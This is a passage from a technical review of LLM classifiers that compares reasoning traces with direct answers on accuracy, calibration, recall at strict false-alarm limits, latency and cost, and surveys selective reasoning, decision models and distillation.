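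The same calculation helps explain an exception. On CovidQA, a set of medical questions, QwQ with reasoning wrongly flagged only 2.4% of the supported answers at the default threshold, so operators would have few false alarms to remove to reach 1%. At that 1% limit, recall was 70.6% with reasoning and 26.6% with direct answers. Reasoning can therefore help even under a strict limit if it produces few false alarms at the default threshold.

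Some apparent mistakes may be errors in the test labels. Liu and colleagues asked three people to re-label a sample of inputs on which GuardReasoner had disagreed with the original label. After the corrections, the 8-billion-parameter model's F1 on harmful requests rose from 81.1 to 89.9. This increase probably overstates the problem, since the reviewers saw the model's explanations and checked only its apparent errors. But even a few wrong labels matter when false alarms must be rare. If 2% of the inputs labelled "safe" were really unsafe, a perfect detector would rank them among the other unsafe inputs. With false alarms limited to 1%, it could flag only about half of the unsafe inputs, so its measured recall would be about 50%.

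### Narrower scores from model judges

Reasoning also narrows the distribution of scores from models that grade other models' answers. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* had judges grade answers from 1 to 9 and measured the standard deviation of their probability distributions over the nine grades. On a scale from 0 to 1, GPT-4o's average standard deviation fell from 0.103 without reasoning to 0.039 with it, and Llama 3.1 8B's fell from 0.101 to 0.060.

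The spread in grades that was lost with reasoning contained useful information. On one benchmark, dropping the reasoning raised the average accuracy of four judges by 1.4 points when the program used the most likely grade, and by 6.5 points when it used the weighted average. Using the most likely grade often produced ties between two answers, while the average could detect a slight preference.

Reasoning still helped the smaller judges when they had to say directly which of two answers was better. One of them, Prometheus 2 7B, was right 75.4% of the time with reasoning and 33.4% without it. The study used only one reasoning prompt for each type of judgement, so other prompts might have produced different results.

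### Is the reasoning at fault, or the use of a single trace?

Relying on one trace could produce confident mistakes even if the model's reasoning were reasonable on average. Suppose 4% of safe messages are ambiguous, and half of the traces for each one interpret it as a threat. With one trace per message, about 2% of safe messages would score 0.99, which exceeds a false-alarm limit of 1%. With ten traces per message, the ambiguous messages would average around 0.5, below messages that every trace identifies as threats.

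Averaging scores across traces would not help if the model misclassified the same messages every time. Those messages would still score 0.99 however many traces the model wrote, and the error would come from the reasoning or from an answer the model had reached before it began reasoning.

Chegini and colleagues did not test averaging over traces, and the study of model judges lists it as untested. Other results give only indirect evidence. Na sampled new traces from a reasoning classifier and found that the majority label differed from the original on 5.08% of inputs. That suggests most labels are stable, but 5% is large compared with a 1% limit on false alarms, and a majority label doesn't show how the scores rank.

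GuardReasoner's second training stage also suggests that reasoning traces for the same input often reach different answers. It used between 14,000 and 23,000 pairs of right and wrong responses, depending on model size, from about 127,500 inputs. Several versions of the model produced those responses with deliberately varied sampling, so a single finished classifier would probably give conflicting answers less often.

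Na also used a probe on the model's hidden states to test whether the decision comes before the reasoning. The probe's confidence that an input was harmful was about 0.67 both early in the trace and at the label. Chegini and colleagues found a steady rise, but they measured the probability of the next token and looked only at false alarms. The two findings could be compatible, because a model could settle on a label early and become more likely to write it as the trace goes on.

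Researchers could separate the two explanations by sampling ten traces for each false alarm. If nearly all of them ended in "unsafe", the reasoning would be causing the error. If they were split between "safe" and "unsafe", averaging across traces should move many of those inputs below the threshold.

At a false positive rate of 1%, Na measured a recall of 10.1% for a reasoning classifier and 44.8% for a smaller model that returned only labels and their probabilities. The two models also differed in architecture and initial training, so the gap can't be attributed to the reasoning trace alone.

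### Ways to recover the lost recall

Asking the model to state its confidence doesn't solve the problem. Chegini and colleagues had QwQ give a confidence score from 0 to 100 with each safety label. The table shows average recall at a false positive rate of 1%.

| Source of the score | Direct | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 30.6% | 16.8% |
| Stated confidence | 10.0% | 15.5% |

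Reasoning improved stated confidence but only brought it close to the weaker result for token probabilities. Without reasoning, stated confidence caught nothing on five of the nine datasets. Models tend to state the same few numbers, and if 3% of safe inputs share the highest one, a program must flag all of them or none. The two kinds of score ranked inputs similarly overall, with an average rank correlation above 0.8, but stated confidence still did worse when false alarms had to be rare.

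Telling models to answer "unsafe" only if they were at least 90% certain worked better. On ToxicChat, this raised recall with reasoning from 21.5% to 40.1% for QwQ and from 35.9% to 55.0% for K2-Think. Direct answers gained less from such instructions but still had higher recall overall.

The most successful remedy was to average the two scores for each input:

combined score = ½ × (direct score + score after reasoning)

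The next table gives the safety results for the five ordinary models, in percent. Recall is again measured at a false positive rate of 1%.

| Model | Accuracy, direct | Accuracy, reasoning | Accuracy, combined | Recall, direct | Recall, reasoning | Recall, combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 1B | 54.5 | 65.8 | 67.2 | 21.7 | 3.5 | 20.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 80.0 | 77.7 | 79.0 | 31.8 | 29.5 | 31.9 |
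| Qwen2.5 7B | 78.6 | 78.9 | 79.2 | 33.5 | 21.7 | 34.3 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 79.4 | 81.9 | 81.8 | 32.6 | 30.4 | 33.9 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 80.5 | 81.8 | 82.2 | 36.1 | 24.1 | 33.0 |

The combined score kept nearly all of the direct score's recall and most of the accuracy gained from reasoning. This is probably because the direct score can rank inputs that score the same after reasoning. Suppose two messages both score 0.99 after reasoning but 0.8 and 0.3 without it. Their combined scores are about 0.90 and 0.65, so a threshold can separate them. On CovidQA, the combined score had higher recall than either score alone, reaching 79.2% for QwQ. Combining the scores still requires a full reasoning trace for every input and a model that can answer directly and whose token probabilities are available.

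### Few false alarms with written reasoning

A strong model can write reasoning and still raise few false alarms. *Prompt Attack Detection with LLM-as-a-Judge and Mixture-of-Models* tested detectors on 770 harmless prompts, selected from the traffic of public-service chatbots in Singapore, and 159 attempts to manipulate such systems. Turning on thinking lowered F1 for every model. But even with thinking off, the models had to write a structured assessment and review their first judgement before giving a final label, so the comparison was between more and less reasoning.

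GPT-5.1 did best with thinking off, with a precision of 97.7% and a recall of 78.6%. It caught about 125 attacks and raised about 3 false alarms on 770 harmless prompts, a false positive rate of 0.4%. With so few harmless prompts, the true rate could be above 1%. As with QwQ on CovidQA, the detector raised so few false alarms at the default threshold that it didn't need a stricter one. Setting one would have been hard anyway, because the detector's label and its low, medium or high confidence rating gave only six possible scores.

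## What do long responses of unpredictable length cost?

Reasoning makes a classifier slower and more expensive, and makes it hard to predict how long any one input will take. In a benchmark of 78,362 questions, the most accurate model reasoned before answering and cost about 70 times as much as a fast model that didn't, though part of its lead in accuracy probably came from being a stronger model. In a test of a single model, reasoning before answering raised accuracy by 5 points compared with answering directly, but made the model's probabilities less reliable.

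### Where the time goes

A language model can read its whole input in parallel because every token is already there. But it writes its output one token at a time, so a trace of 300 tokens takes 300 runs of the network, one after another. Roughly:

response time = waiting + reading the input + (output tokens × time per token)

Suppose reading the input takes 0.05 seconds and each output token takes 0.01 seconds. A one-token label arrives after 0.06 seconds, and a label at the end of a 300-token trace arrives after about 3 seconds.

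Longer traces also cost more. Output tokens cost about five times as much as input tokens, according to *Introducing System One Models and Jev* (Almeida, 2026). At that rate, answering a 200-token prompt with a one-token label costs as much as 205 input tokens. Adding a 300-token trace before the label raises the cost to 1,705 input tokens, about eight times as much.

Reasoning slows some models much more than others. In *Synthetic Personalities*, Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026) used three open models to predict how 500 people in a German survey had answered 183 questions, based on their other answers. Reasoning made each prediction 3 times slower with Ministral 3, 5 times slower with Gemma 4 and 21 times slower with Qwen 3. Average accuracy changed by no more than 2 points for any model, though Qwen and Gemma got somewhat better at predicting which people would give higher answers than others.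 Gemma used the same trained model with and without reasoning, while Qwen and Ministral used separate versions trained to reason.

In the Wharton School report *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) timed eight older commercial models on 198 difficult multiple-choice science questions. For models without built-in reasoning, "Think step by step" added 5 to 15 seconds compared with an instruction to answer directly, an increase of 35% to 600%. For models that already reasoned, the same prompt added 10 to 20 seconds, or 20% to 80%, and changed average accuracy by only about 3% in either direction. Those models reasoned under both prompts, so their delay measures the time added by asking for more reasoning.

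### Why the average isn't enough

Suppose nine responses in ten have 200 tokens, the tenth has 2,000, and each token takes 0.01 seconds to generate. The median response takes 2 seconds and the average is 3.8, but one response in ten takes 20 seconds. A website that checks each comment before publishing it has to plan for 20-second waits.

Long traces also delay other people's requests. If requests arrive at random and a server handles one at a time, a standard result in queueing theory, the Pollaczek–Khinchine formula, gives the average wait before processing begins:

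average wait = λ × (mean² + variance) / (2 × (1 − λ × mean))

λ is the number of requests per second, and the mean and variance are those of the processing time. If a server is busy half the time and every trace takes exactly 3.8 seconds, requests wait 1.9 seconds on average. With the mixture of 2-second and 20-second traces, they wait 5.7 seconds on average, although the mean processing time is the same.

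Real servers usually process many requests together, because a graphics chip (GPU) can compute the next token for dozens of texts in little more time than for one. In the simplest arrangement, the whole batch has to wait for its longest member. The chance that a batch of 32 contains at least one 2,000-token trace is:

1 − 0.9³² = 97%

Nearly every batch runs for 2,000 tokens, although the average reasoning trace is only 380 tokens long, so about four fifths of the capacity goes unused. One-token answers avoid this because they all finish at the same time.

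Modern serving software such as vLLM avoids most of this waste by starting a new request as soon as a trace finishes. But the long traces still take 20 seconds. The server also has to keep intermediate results in memory for every token of every unfinished text, which makes it impossible to predict how many requests will fit.

The total cost of a large job is easier to predict than the length of a single response. In the example, the standard deviation is 540 tokens per trace, so a sample of 1,000 traces estimates the average length with a standard error of about 17 tokens. That is accurate enough to price a million inputs, provided they resemble the sample. Unusually difficult messages could raise the bill even if the number of messages stayed the same.

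Developers can cap response time with a token limit. A limit of 1,000 tokens would reduce the longest response from 20 seconds to 10, but it would cut off one trace in ten. Even a generous limit may cut off some responses, as happened in thinking mode in Ariel and colleagues' tests.

### Models that return probabilities without text

Decision models avoid these problems because they return a probability for each option instead of text. TypeSafe AI launched one, Jev, in September 2026. According to the company's *Introduction*, Jev can choose an option from a list, give a score on a described scale, or judge whether a statement is true. It evaluates all the questions about a text in parallel and independently, so adding questions hardly changes the response time.

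Almeida, the company's founder, gives Jev's response time as 70 to 500 milliseconds and its price as 4.2 cents per million input tokens, with no charge for output. The price of a decision therefore depends only on the length of the input, which the user knows beforehand. Jev can still choose a wrong answer from the list, so Almeida's claim that it can't hallucinate is true only in the sense that it can't return an answer outside the list.

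TypeSafe AI hasn't published its research on how Jev works. Hume (2026) probed it with 10,000 requests for *Jev's Architecture Unmasked*, which describes the basic idea as keeping a pretrained language model's knowledge but reading probabilities directly from its internal representations. Training then adjusts those probabilities to match known outcomes.

Larger companies soon offered similar products. Jaloza (2026) introduced Microsoft's in *Microsoft-Decision-1* on 9 October, and OpenAI made its Decisions API generally available on 22 October. The API uses GPT-6 Luna, which is also available as an ordinary text-writing model. In *Build more responsive apps with the Decisions API* (2026), OpenAI describes the API as up to 10 times faster than Luna through the usual interface. In *Microsoft-Decision-1 as a judge in Foundry Evaluations*, Kim and Qardahji (2026) recommend Microsoft's model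 for checking other models' work when the user needs only an answer and a measure of certainty.

The missing paragraph is also a drawback because the user can't see which part of a message led Jev to mark it as spam, as Willison (2026) points out in *Jev introduces a new shape of LLM*. Decision models also leave more work to the developer. TypeSafe AI advises splitting any question that needs extended reasoning into simpler ones and combining the answers in code.

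### A benchmark of fast and slow decisions

*System1-Arena* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares decision models with ordinary language models on the same questions. The name comes from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's distinction between fast, automatic judgement (System 1) and slow deliberation (System 2). The main part of the benchmark contains 78,362 questions in 87 tasks, including sentiment, phishing, legal documents, computer code, safety and forecasting. The answer to each question is yes or no, one of up to 255 options, or a level on a scale of up to ten. The correct labels come from the original datasets, and every task counts equally in the overall score.

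The researchers obtained probabilities in three ways:

- **Decision models** returned a probability for each option directly.
- **Commercial language models** wrote a number for each option in a JSON object. The researchers rescaled the numbers to add up to one and counted any missing option as zero.
- **Open language models** received one question per prompt, and the researchers read and rescaled the probabilities of the label tokens.

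They turned reasoning off wherever they could. Claude Opus 5.5 doesn't allow this, so they ran it at its lowest effort setting. The table shows the results for four of the systems.

| | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Luna | Jev | Decisions API (GPT-6 Luna) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | lowest effort | off | none | none |
| Accuracy | 81.1% | 71.2% | 72.6% | 68.6% |
| Brier score | 0.232 | 0.461 | 0.349 | 0.424 |
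| Median response time | 2.29 s | 1.28 s | 0.32 s | 0.14 s |
| Output tokens per request | 132 | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| Price per 1,000 requests | $10.38 | $0.143 | $0.052 | $0.111 |

The Brier score here is the summed version, which runs from 0 to 2. Opus had the best score of any model. But Cook and Song found that the three methods can produce different probabilities even from the same model, so differences in the Brier score partly reflect the method.

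Jev answered about 4 times as fast as Luna and 7 times as fast as Opus. Almeida's launch post gives a figure of 40 to 200 times for comparable models, but the response times it uses for those models range from 3 to 329 seconds, and Opus at its lowest effort was faster than any of them. All these times include the network, and because they are medians, they don't show how slow the slowest responses were. Chen and colleagues also sampled only one response per request, so they couldn't measure how much a model's answers vary between runs.

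The Decisions API uses the same model as Luna and was 9 times faster, close to OpenAI's figure. Its accuracy was 2.6 points lower, but more than half of that loss came from four tasks on subjective judgements, where accuracy fell from 69.0% to 38.3%. The service refuses some inputs, and these counted as wrong answers, which may explain part of that drop.

Opus's lead over Luna depended strongly on the task. It was 18 points on tables and other structured data, 16 on code and also 16 on knowledge and reasoning, but only 7 on basic text classification, such as topics and sentiment. On safety, Opus was slightly behind. This fits the earlier evidence that reasoning helps most when a task requires several steps, although the models also differ in other ways.

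A slow answer can also be wrong by the time it arrives. The benchmark includes simulations of driving, video games and drone flight that keep running while the model responds. The software delays each model's actions by that model's usual response time, so a slower model acts on older information.

### What does an extra correct label cost?

At these prices, a million requests would cost $10,380 with Opus, $143 with Luna and $52 with Jev. If each request contains one question, Opus gives about 99,000 more correct labels than Luna:

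($10,380 − $143) / 99,000 = about $0.10 per extra correct label

The true cost is probably lower, closer to 6 cents, because requests in the benchmark contained about 1.8 questions on average. Whether that is worth paying depends on how much harm a wrong label does. A company that loses $5 whenever it sends a complaint to the wrong department would save money by using Opus, but a website that sorts film reviews by tone probably wouldn't.

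The calculation compares two different models, so it doesn't isolate the cost of reasoning. GPT-6 Sol, a stronger OpenAI model, reached 77.4% accuracy with reasoning turned off, which closes 6.2 points of the 9.9-point gap between Luna and Opus. A million requests to Sol would cost $2,833. With one question per request, going from Luna to Sol costs about 4 cents per extra correct label, and going from Sol to Opus about 20 cents. Grok 4.7, which always reasons, wrote 765 tokens and took 6.7 seconds per request, but its accuracy was 77.5%, about the same as Sol's. On basic text classification, Sol came within 2 points of Opus.

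### The same model with and without a trace

Chen and colleagues also ran four open models in thinking mode, which comes closer to isolating the effect of reasoning. Each model generated one trace per question, up to 2,048 tokens long, without being told how much of it would be used. They then kept only the first 128, 256, 512 or 1,024 tokens, or the whole trace, and read the label probabilities at that point.

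The largest budget raised accuracy for all four models. The table shows the results for Qwen3.8-27B and Decision-2.0-Vega-27B, a decision model that other developers trained further from Qwen3.8-27B.

| Model | Accuracy | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B, thinking off | 70.2% | 0.391 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, thinking on, up to 2,048 tokens | 75.6% | 0.430 |
| Decision-2.0-Vega-27B, no text | 73.0% | 0.343 |

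Reasoning made Qwen more accurate but also overconfident. Its average confidence in the chosen option rose from 81.4% to 97.4%, about 22 points above its accuracy of 75.6%. After reasoning, its probabilities carried little information. Its Brier score was 0.43, only slightly better than the 2 × 0.244, or about 0.49, that a model with the same accuracy would score if it were completely certain of every answer. With thinking off, Qwen scored 0.39, compared with about 0.60 for complete certainty.

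The decision model gained about half as much accuracy as reasoning did, and its Brier score improved. The comparison is imperfect because the decision model had extra training, but it shows that a model can become more accurate at such decisions without writing a reasoning trace.

Very short budgets could be worse than no reasoning. With 128 tokens, accuracy fell from 69.7% to 56.3% for DiffusionGemma, a Google model that writes text in blocks, and by 4.6 points for Gemma-4-26B-A4B. The thinking prompt with an empty trace lowered accuracy by 13.5 and 3.6 points, respectively. Most of the harm therefore came from putting the models in thinking mode and then making them answer too early, rather than from the half-finished reasoning. Chen and colleagues observed that under this prompt the models often tended to continue thinking instead of answering.

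The empty trace also lowered Qwen's accuracy, by 2.1 points. If that lower score were the baseline, reasoning would seem to add 7.5 points instead of 5.4. This is another case where the apparent gain depends on which direct answer it is measured against.

The experiment's thinking runs took 58.8 hours in total on H100 GPUs. Direct answers from the same four models would take about 3 hours, based on the published cost per request, so reasoning used roughly 20 times as much computing. This estimate is uncertain because the 58.8 hours include reading the label at every budget, and the two sets of runs may have used the hardware differently.

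### Does the same input get the same label?

Reasoning can make both the response time and the label less predictable. Meincke and colleagues asked every question 25 times under each prompt, then measured average accuracy and the share of questions that a model answered correctly every time.

Step-by-step prompting generally raised the average accuracy of models without built-in reasoning, by as much as 13.5% for Gemini 2.0 Flash. But the share of questions answered correctly all 25 times rose only for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, by 10.1%. It hardly changed for GPT-4o and fell for the other three, including by 17.2% for Gemini 1.5 Pro. It also fell by 13.1% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which has built-in reasoning, when step-by-step prompting was added.

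Both results can be true because getting 25 answers right in a row is a strict test. A model that gives the right label with a probability of 0.99 passes 78% of the time, while one at 0.95 passes only 28% of the time. Suppose reasoning raises the probability of a right label from 0.30 to 0.60 on a hard question and lowers it from 0.99 to 0.95 on an easy one. Average accuracy rises by 13 points, but the chance of passing the test on the easy question falls from 78% to 28%.

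Meincke and colleagues likewise suggest that reasoning helps with difficult questions but occasionally introduces errors on easy ones. Their questions were far harder than most classification tasks, so the size of the effect may not carry over. But a typical classifier receives mostly easy inputs, where there are more correct answers for reasoning to spoil than mistakes for it to fix. Because the errors are occasional, a customer who submits the same complaint twice could also see it go to two different departments.

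## How can the benefit be kept at lower cost?

A classifier can keep most of the accuracy gained from reasoning while writing fewer or shorter traces, but the savings are usually smaller than a simple calculation suggests. Labelled data often helps more than reasoning. In one study of a 7-billion-parameter model, chain-of-thought prompting added about 1 point to the average score, while training on labelled data added about 26.

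### Reasoning only about doubtful inputs

In selective reasoning, the program first reads the label probabilities of a direct answer. If the top probability reaches a threshold, the program returns that label. Otherwise, it has the model reason and returns the label that follows the reasoning trace.

As an invented example, suppose 80% of inputs reach the threshold and direct answers are right for 97% of them. On the other 20%, direct answers are right 70% of the time and reasoned answers 80% of the time.

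direct answers only: 0.8 × 97% + 0.2 × 70% = 91.6%
selective reasoning: 0.8 × 97% + 0.2 × 80% = 93.6%

Suppose a direct answer uses 1 unit of compute and a reasoned answer uses 50. A classifier that answers every input directly, then reasons about 20% of them, uses an average of 1 + 0.2 × 50 = 11 units per input, compared with 50 if it reasons about every input. Selective reasoning can also be more accurate. If reasoning lowered accuracy on the other 80%, the easy inputs, from 97% to 96%, a classifier that always reasoned would reach 92.8% overall, compared with 93.6% for the selective one.

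The scheme works only if the direct classifier is unsure when it is wrong. The classifier here gets 84 of 1,000 inputs wrong. Sixty of those mistakes are among the 200 doubtful inputs, and reasoning corrects a net 20 of them. If the classifier were instead confident about 45 of those 60, only 15 mistakes would reach the reasoning step. Correcting a third of them would fix 5 and raise accuracy to just 92.1% for the same 11 units.

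Some models are nearly certain even when they are wrong. In *System1-Arena*, Chen and colleagues found that Gemma-4-31B gave its chosen option a probability of at least 0.999 on 87% of questions, although its accuracy was only 73.9%. Even if all its other answers were wrong, roughly 15% of these near-certain answers would have to be wrong too. A confidence threshold of 0.95 would accept all of those mistakes.

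### What selective reasoning saves in practice

*ThinkJev* (Ding, Yang and Liu, 2026) tested the method on Qwen models that can answer directly or think first. It used labelled development data to find the threshold that needed the least computation while keeping accuracy within 1 point of always thinking, then applied that threshold to new inputs. The table shows results for Qwen3.5-27B, in percent.

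| Test data | Direct | Always thinking | Selective | Inputs that needed thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLINC150: what does a user want? | 95.5 | 97.5 | 97.2 | 9.8 |
| BANKING77: what does a bank customer want? | 85.0 | 86.4 | 86.4 | 18.9 |
| WANLI: does one sentence follow from another? | 75.5 | 81.1 | 79.2 | 32.7 |
| All routine decisions, including these three | 77.6 | 80.8 | 80.7 | 39.5 |
| All 8,359 decisions, including exams and arithmetic | 62.2 | 82.7 | 81.6 | 62.4 |

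On the two sets of user requests, selective reasoning kept nearly all of the gain while skipping at least 80% of the reasoning traces. The gains were small, and the 1.4 points on BANKING77 amount to about seven test questions. Part of the improvement may come from the selective system averaging its direct answers over several orderings of the options, rather than from reasoning. Averaging alone raised accuracy on the full set from 62.2% to 64.2%.

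Before the experiment, Ding and colleagues set a target of using thinking on no more than half of all decisions. All four models missed it because they needed thinking on 61% to 75%. A low probability indicates that the direct answer is likely to be wrong, but not that thinking would correct it. On the 2,626 routine decisions, thinking corrected 183 wrong answers and made 99 correct answers wrong. A perfect selector would have used thinking only on the 183 decisions it corrected, which is 7% of the total instead of 39.5%.

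Token savings were smaller still. Qwen3.5-27B skipped thinking on 38% of all decisions but saved only 19% of the tokens, because the inputs it skipped would have had traces about half the average length. Similarly, in the invented example, if traces for the doubtful inputs used 100 units instead of the average 50, selective reasoning would use 21 units per input rather than 11.

It also does not shorten the longest waits. On one GPU, Qwen3.5-4B took about 0.15 seconds to read the prompt and answer directly, while thinking took a median of 30 seconds.

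### Choosing the signal and the threshold

*Can Confidence Estimates Decide When Chain-of-Thought Is Necessary for LLMs?* (Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues, 2025) compared four signals of a model's confidence on seven sets of multiple-choice and short-answer questions. With GPT-OSS-20B, using the margin between the two most likely tokens cut the share of questions that needed reasoning to 68% and lowered accuracy by 0.8 points. With Qwen3-32B, the margin did not reduce the share, but asking the model whether its answer was true cut it to 74%. Asking a model to state its confidence in words saved almost no reasoning with any of the three models tested. Developers therefore have to test the signals on the model they plan to use.

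A program could instead learn to predict when reasoning will help. *Fast Thinking for Large Language Models* (2025) trains a small classifier, *GainRouter*, on pairs of direct and reasoned answers. The paper labels an input as worth reasoning about only if the reasoned answer was right and the direct answer was wrong, and it leaves out inputs on which both were wrong. Ding and colleagues simply asked the model whether it could make the decision "at a glance". For three of the four models, the reply was better than the label probability at identifying the inputs that benefited from reasoning.

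*UCCI* (2026) notes that a threshold that works for one stream of inputs often fails for another. It recommends converting the model's uncertainty into an estimated probability of error before applying a threshold. On the paper's own data, this reduced the calibration error from 0.12 to 0.03. The conversion needs labelled examples from the new source.

With enough labelled examples, a statistical test can also limit the errors among direct answers. Ding and colleagues looked for a threshold at which, with 95% confidence, no more than 5% of accepted answers would be wrong. Under this rule, Qwen3.5-27B could make 24.5% of decisions directly, and 3.9% of those answers were wrong. Qwen3.5-4B could make 6.5% directly, and Qwen3.5-9B none, because even its most confident answers included too many mistakes.

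The results look better for models that judge chatbot replies. *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026) describes a judge that gives quick verdicts on some cases and reasons about others. The 8-billion-parameter version was right 92.0% of the time, compared with 91.9% when it always reasoned, and used 39% fewer tokens. The 4-billion-parameter version gave quick verdicts on 79% of safety cases, with no loss of accuracy, but on only 18% of cases that tested reasoning.

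A filter with a strict limit on false alarms also has to rank direct and reasoned answers in a single list, so the program must first put their probabilities on the same scale. Averaging both scores for every input, as Chegini and colleagues did, would avoid this step, but the model would still have to reason about every input.

### Training a model to decide when to think

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *AdaptThink*, used reinforcement learning to teach a reasoning model to choose for itself. The aim was to skip thinking as often as possible without becoming less accurate than the original model. For an input x and a response y, the training signal is:

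A(x, y) = δ × skip(y) + R(x, y) − R_ref(x)

Here skip(y) is 1 if the response skips thinking and 0 if it doesn't, R(x, y) is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and R_ref(x) is the original model's average accuracy on the same input. The bonus δ was 0.05 in the main experiments, so training favoured skipping when thinking would add less than 5 percentage points to accuracy. For example, the model should learn to answer directly if thinking would raise the chance of a right label from 0.93 to 0.96, but to think if it would raise that chance from 0.70 to 0.80.

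A reasoning model hardly ever skips thinking at first, so it would get little chance to learn when skipping works. Zhang and colleagues therefore made the model skip thinking in half of its training responses and think in the rest. *AdaThinking-E* (2026) reports the opposite failure, in which a model under ordinary reinforcement learning soon stopped thinking altogether, even on hard questions.

Zhang and colleagues trained two models, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, on 40,000 mathematics problems. On three mathematics tests, the smaller model's responses became 53% shorter on average and its accuracy rose by 2.4 points. The larger model's responses became 40% shorter and its accuracy rose by 2.3 points. The reward for skipping probably didn't cause the rise in accuracy, since the smaller model gained 5.5 points when that reward, δ, was zero.

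The closest test to classification was MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions. The larger model skipped thinking on only 16% of them. Its responses became 32% shorter, and its accuracy hardly changed, from 63.4% to 63.6%. Before this training, the same model wrote an average of 128 tokens per MMLU question even with its thinking section empty, so a classifier that skips thinking would still have to extract the label from a paragraph.

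According to *Efficiently Learning To Reason or Not to Reason* (2026), many studies of this kind of training still rely largely on mathematics, which leaves open whether models choose well on other inputs. *SingGuard* (2026) applies it to classification, with a content-moderation model for text and images. The model is trained to answer ordinary cases directly and to reason mainly about hard ones, such as rules that have just changed, content that nearly qualifies for an exemption, and pictures that are harmful only in combination with their captions. This division seems sensible, because a direct classifier can't have learned a rule introduced after its training.

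### Shorter traces

Chain of Draft, which Silei Xu and colleagues introduced in 2025, shortens responses by prompting the model for brief notes on each step instead of full explanations. A program can also limit the reasoning trace, and most of the evidence from decisions with fixed options concerns such limits. Ding and colleagues stopped each of Qwen3.5-27B's traces at several points and read the label probabilities at each one. These are the results for all 8,359 decisions.

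| Limit on thinking tokens | 0 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 | 2,048 | 4,096 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 61.8% | 62.7% | 68.9% | 77.4% | 81.4% | 82.7% |

The first 256 tokens added less than a point, so reasoning under a tight limit would have used extra tokens for almost no benefit. In *System1-Arena*, a 128-token limit even made some models less accurate than they were when answering directly. But the table includes many multi-step problems, and simpler classification tasks may need less text.

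A model that writes short traces by default does better under such limits. Qwen3.8-27B averaged 722 thinking tokens, against 1,856 for Qwen3.5-27B, and was already at 69.5% after 256 tokens. A prompt for concise reasoning might have a similar effect, since the model could plan a short argument instead of having a long one cut off. But it could also remove useful detail. In Guo and colleagues' tests, traces with a higher token limit did better than ordinary ones, mainly on irony and sarcasm.

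The program can check the label probabilities at intervals and stop the reasoning once one of them is high enough, instead of setting one limit for all inputs. Ding and colleagues combined this with selective reasoning. Qwen3.5-27B answered 35.5% of decisions directly, stopped early on 25.5% and finished its trace on 39.0%. The combination matched the 81.6% accuracy of selective reasoning alone and reduced token use from 81% to 72% of the amount needed for always thinking. With Qwen3.8-27B, whose traces were already short, early stopping saved almost no additional tokens.

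Early stopping depends on probabilities that become too extreme as the trace grows. To correct them, Ding and colleagues divided the model's raw scores by a factor fitted on labelled data. For Qwen3.5-27B, the factor rose from 1.6 with an empty trace to 4.1 with a full one. A developer who changes the token limit therefore has to refit the factor.

### Reasoning during training only

A classifier can also learn from reasoning during training and then answer without writing any out. In *Distilling Step-by-Step* (2023), Hsieh and colleagues trained small models to produce both labels and rationales, using explanations written by a larger model. After training, a small model could give the label alone, so the rationales added no computation to each answer.

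Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Dual-Head Reasoning Distillation*, applied the idea to newer models. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the rationales, and the training minimized a weighted sum of two errors:

total error = β × (error in the label) + α × (error in predicting the text)

The text consists of the input, the rationale and the label. The part of the network that predicts the label receives only the input, so the rationale can't reveal the answer. The rationale affects the prediction only by changing the parameters that both tasks share.

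Xu and colleagues tested four models on seven tasks from SuperGLUE, a language-understanding benchmark. Training with rationales, rather than on labels alone, raised the average score by 0.6 to 1.2 points for three of the models and by 4.2 for Llama 3.2 3B. More than half of the 4.2-point gain came from one task, choosing the more plausible cause or effect of an event. Pairing inputs with the wrong rationales lowered the average score of Llama 3.1 8B from 87.5 to 82.5, so the content of the rationales mattered.

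The trained classifiers handled 96 to 142 times as many inputs per second as the same models writing traces. But each result comes from a single training run, and gains of about a point could be partly due to chance.

Rationales can also make a classifier worse. *Investigating the Impact of Rationales for LLMs on Natural Language Understanding* (Shi, Bian and colleagues, 2025) compared several ways of using them on Chinese tasks such as topic classification and detecting an author's stance. The table shows average scores over five tasks for a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters.

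| What the model learned to write | What it wrote in use | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Label only | label | 73.4 |
| Rationale, then label | rationale, then label | 61.3 |
| Label, then rationale | label | 68.1 |
| Labels and rationales as separate tasks, errors pooled | label | 70.5 |
| Labels and rationales as separate tasks, errors averaged separately | label | 77.0 |

Only the last method beat training on labels. Shi and colleagues say this is because training usually averages the error over all tokens. If a label has 2 tokens and its rationale has 98, the label accounts for only 2% of the total, so the model learns to write good explanations but predicts labels less well. Averaging the label and rationale errors separately avoids this, as do the two terms in Xu and colleagues' formula. The benefit still varied by task, at 0.5 points for topics, 2.9 for stance and 6.2 for reading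 comprehension that required common sense.

Another variant is RAKSHAK, a classifier for toxic messages described in *ShriNep@EEUCA 2026* (2026). It receives a rationale with each message during training but only the message once deployed, so it might learn to rely on rationales that are no longer available.

Reasoning can also happen in the network's hidden states instead of in words. CoLaGuard, a safety classifier described in *Robust and Efficient Guardrails with Latent Reasoning* (2026), matched GuardReasoner's average F1 of 83.8 with 8 billion parameters and used 13 tokens per input instead of 289. But a reviewer gets no explanation to check. It is also unclear how much the hidden reasoning contributes, since Na found that a model trained on GuardReasoner's labels alone did as well as one trained on the traces.

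### Labelled examples instead of reasoning

Putting labelled examples in the prompt requires no training. Huang and Wang tested this alongside thinking modes, so the two can be compared directly. The table shows average F1 for the seven models whose thinking mode can be switched on or off.

| Dataset | Direct, no examples | Thinking, no examples | Direct, best number of examples | Median slowdown from thinking |
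|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, 2 labels | 96.7 | 97.1 | 97.9 | 3.9 times |
| Amazon, 5 labels | 73.3 | 73.8 | 82.8 | 4.4 times |
| GoEmotions, 27 labels | 32.5 | 36.7 | 38.3 | 6.5 times |

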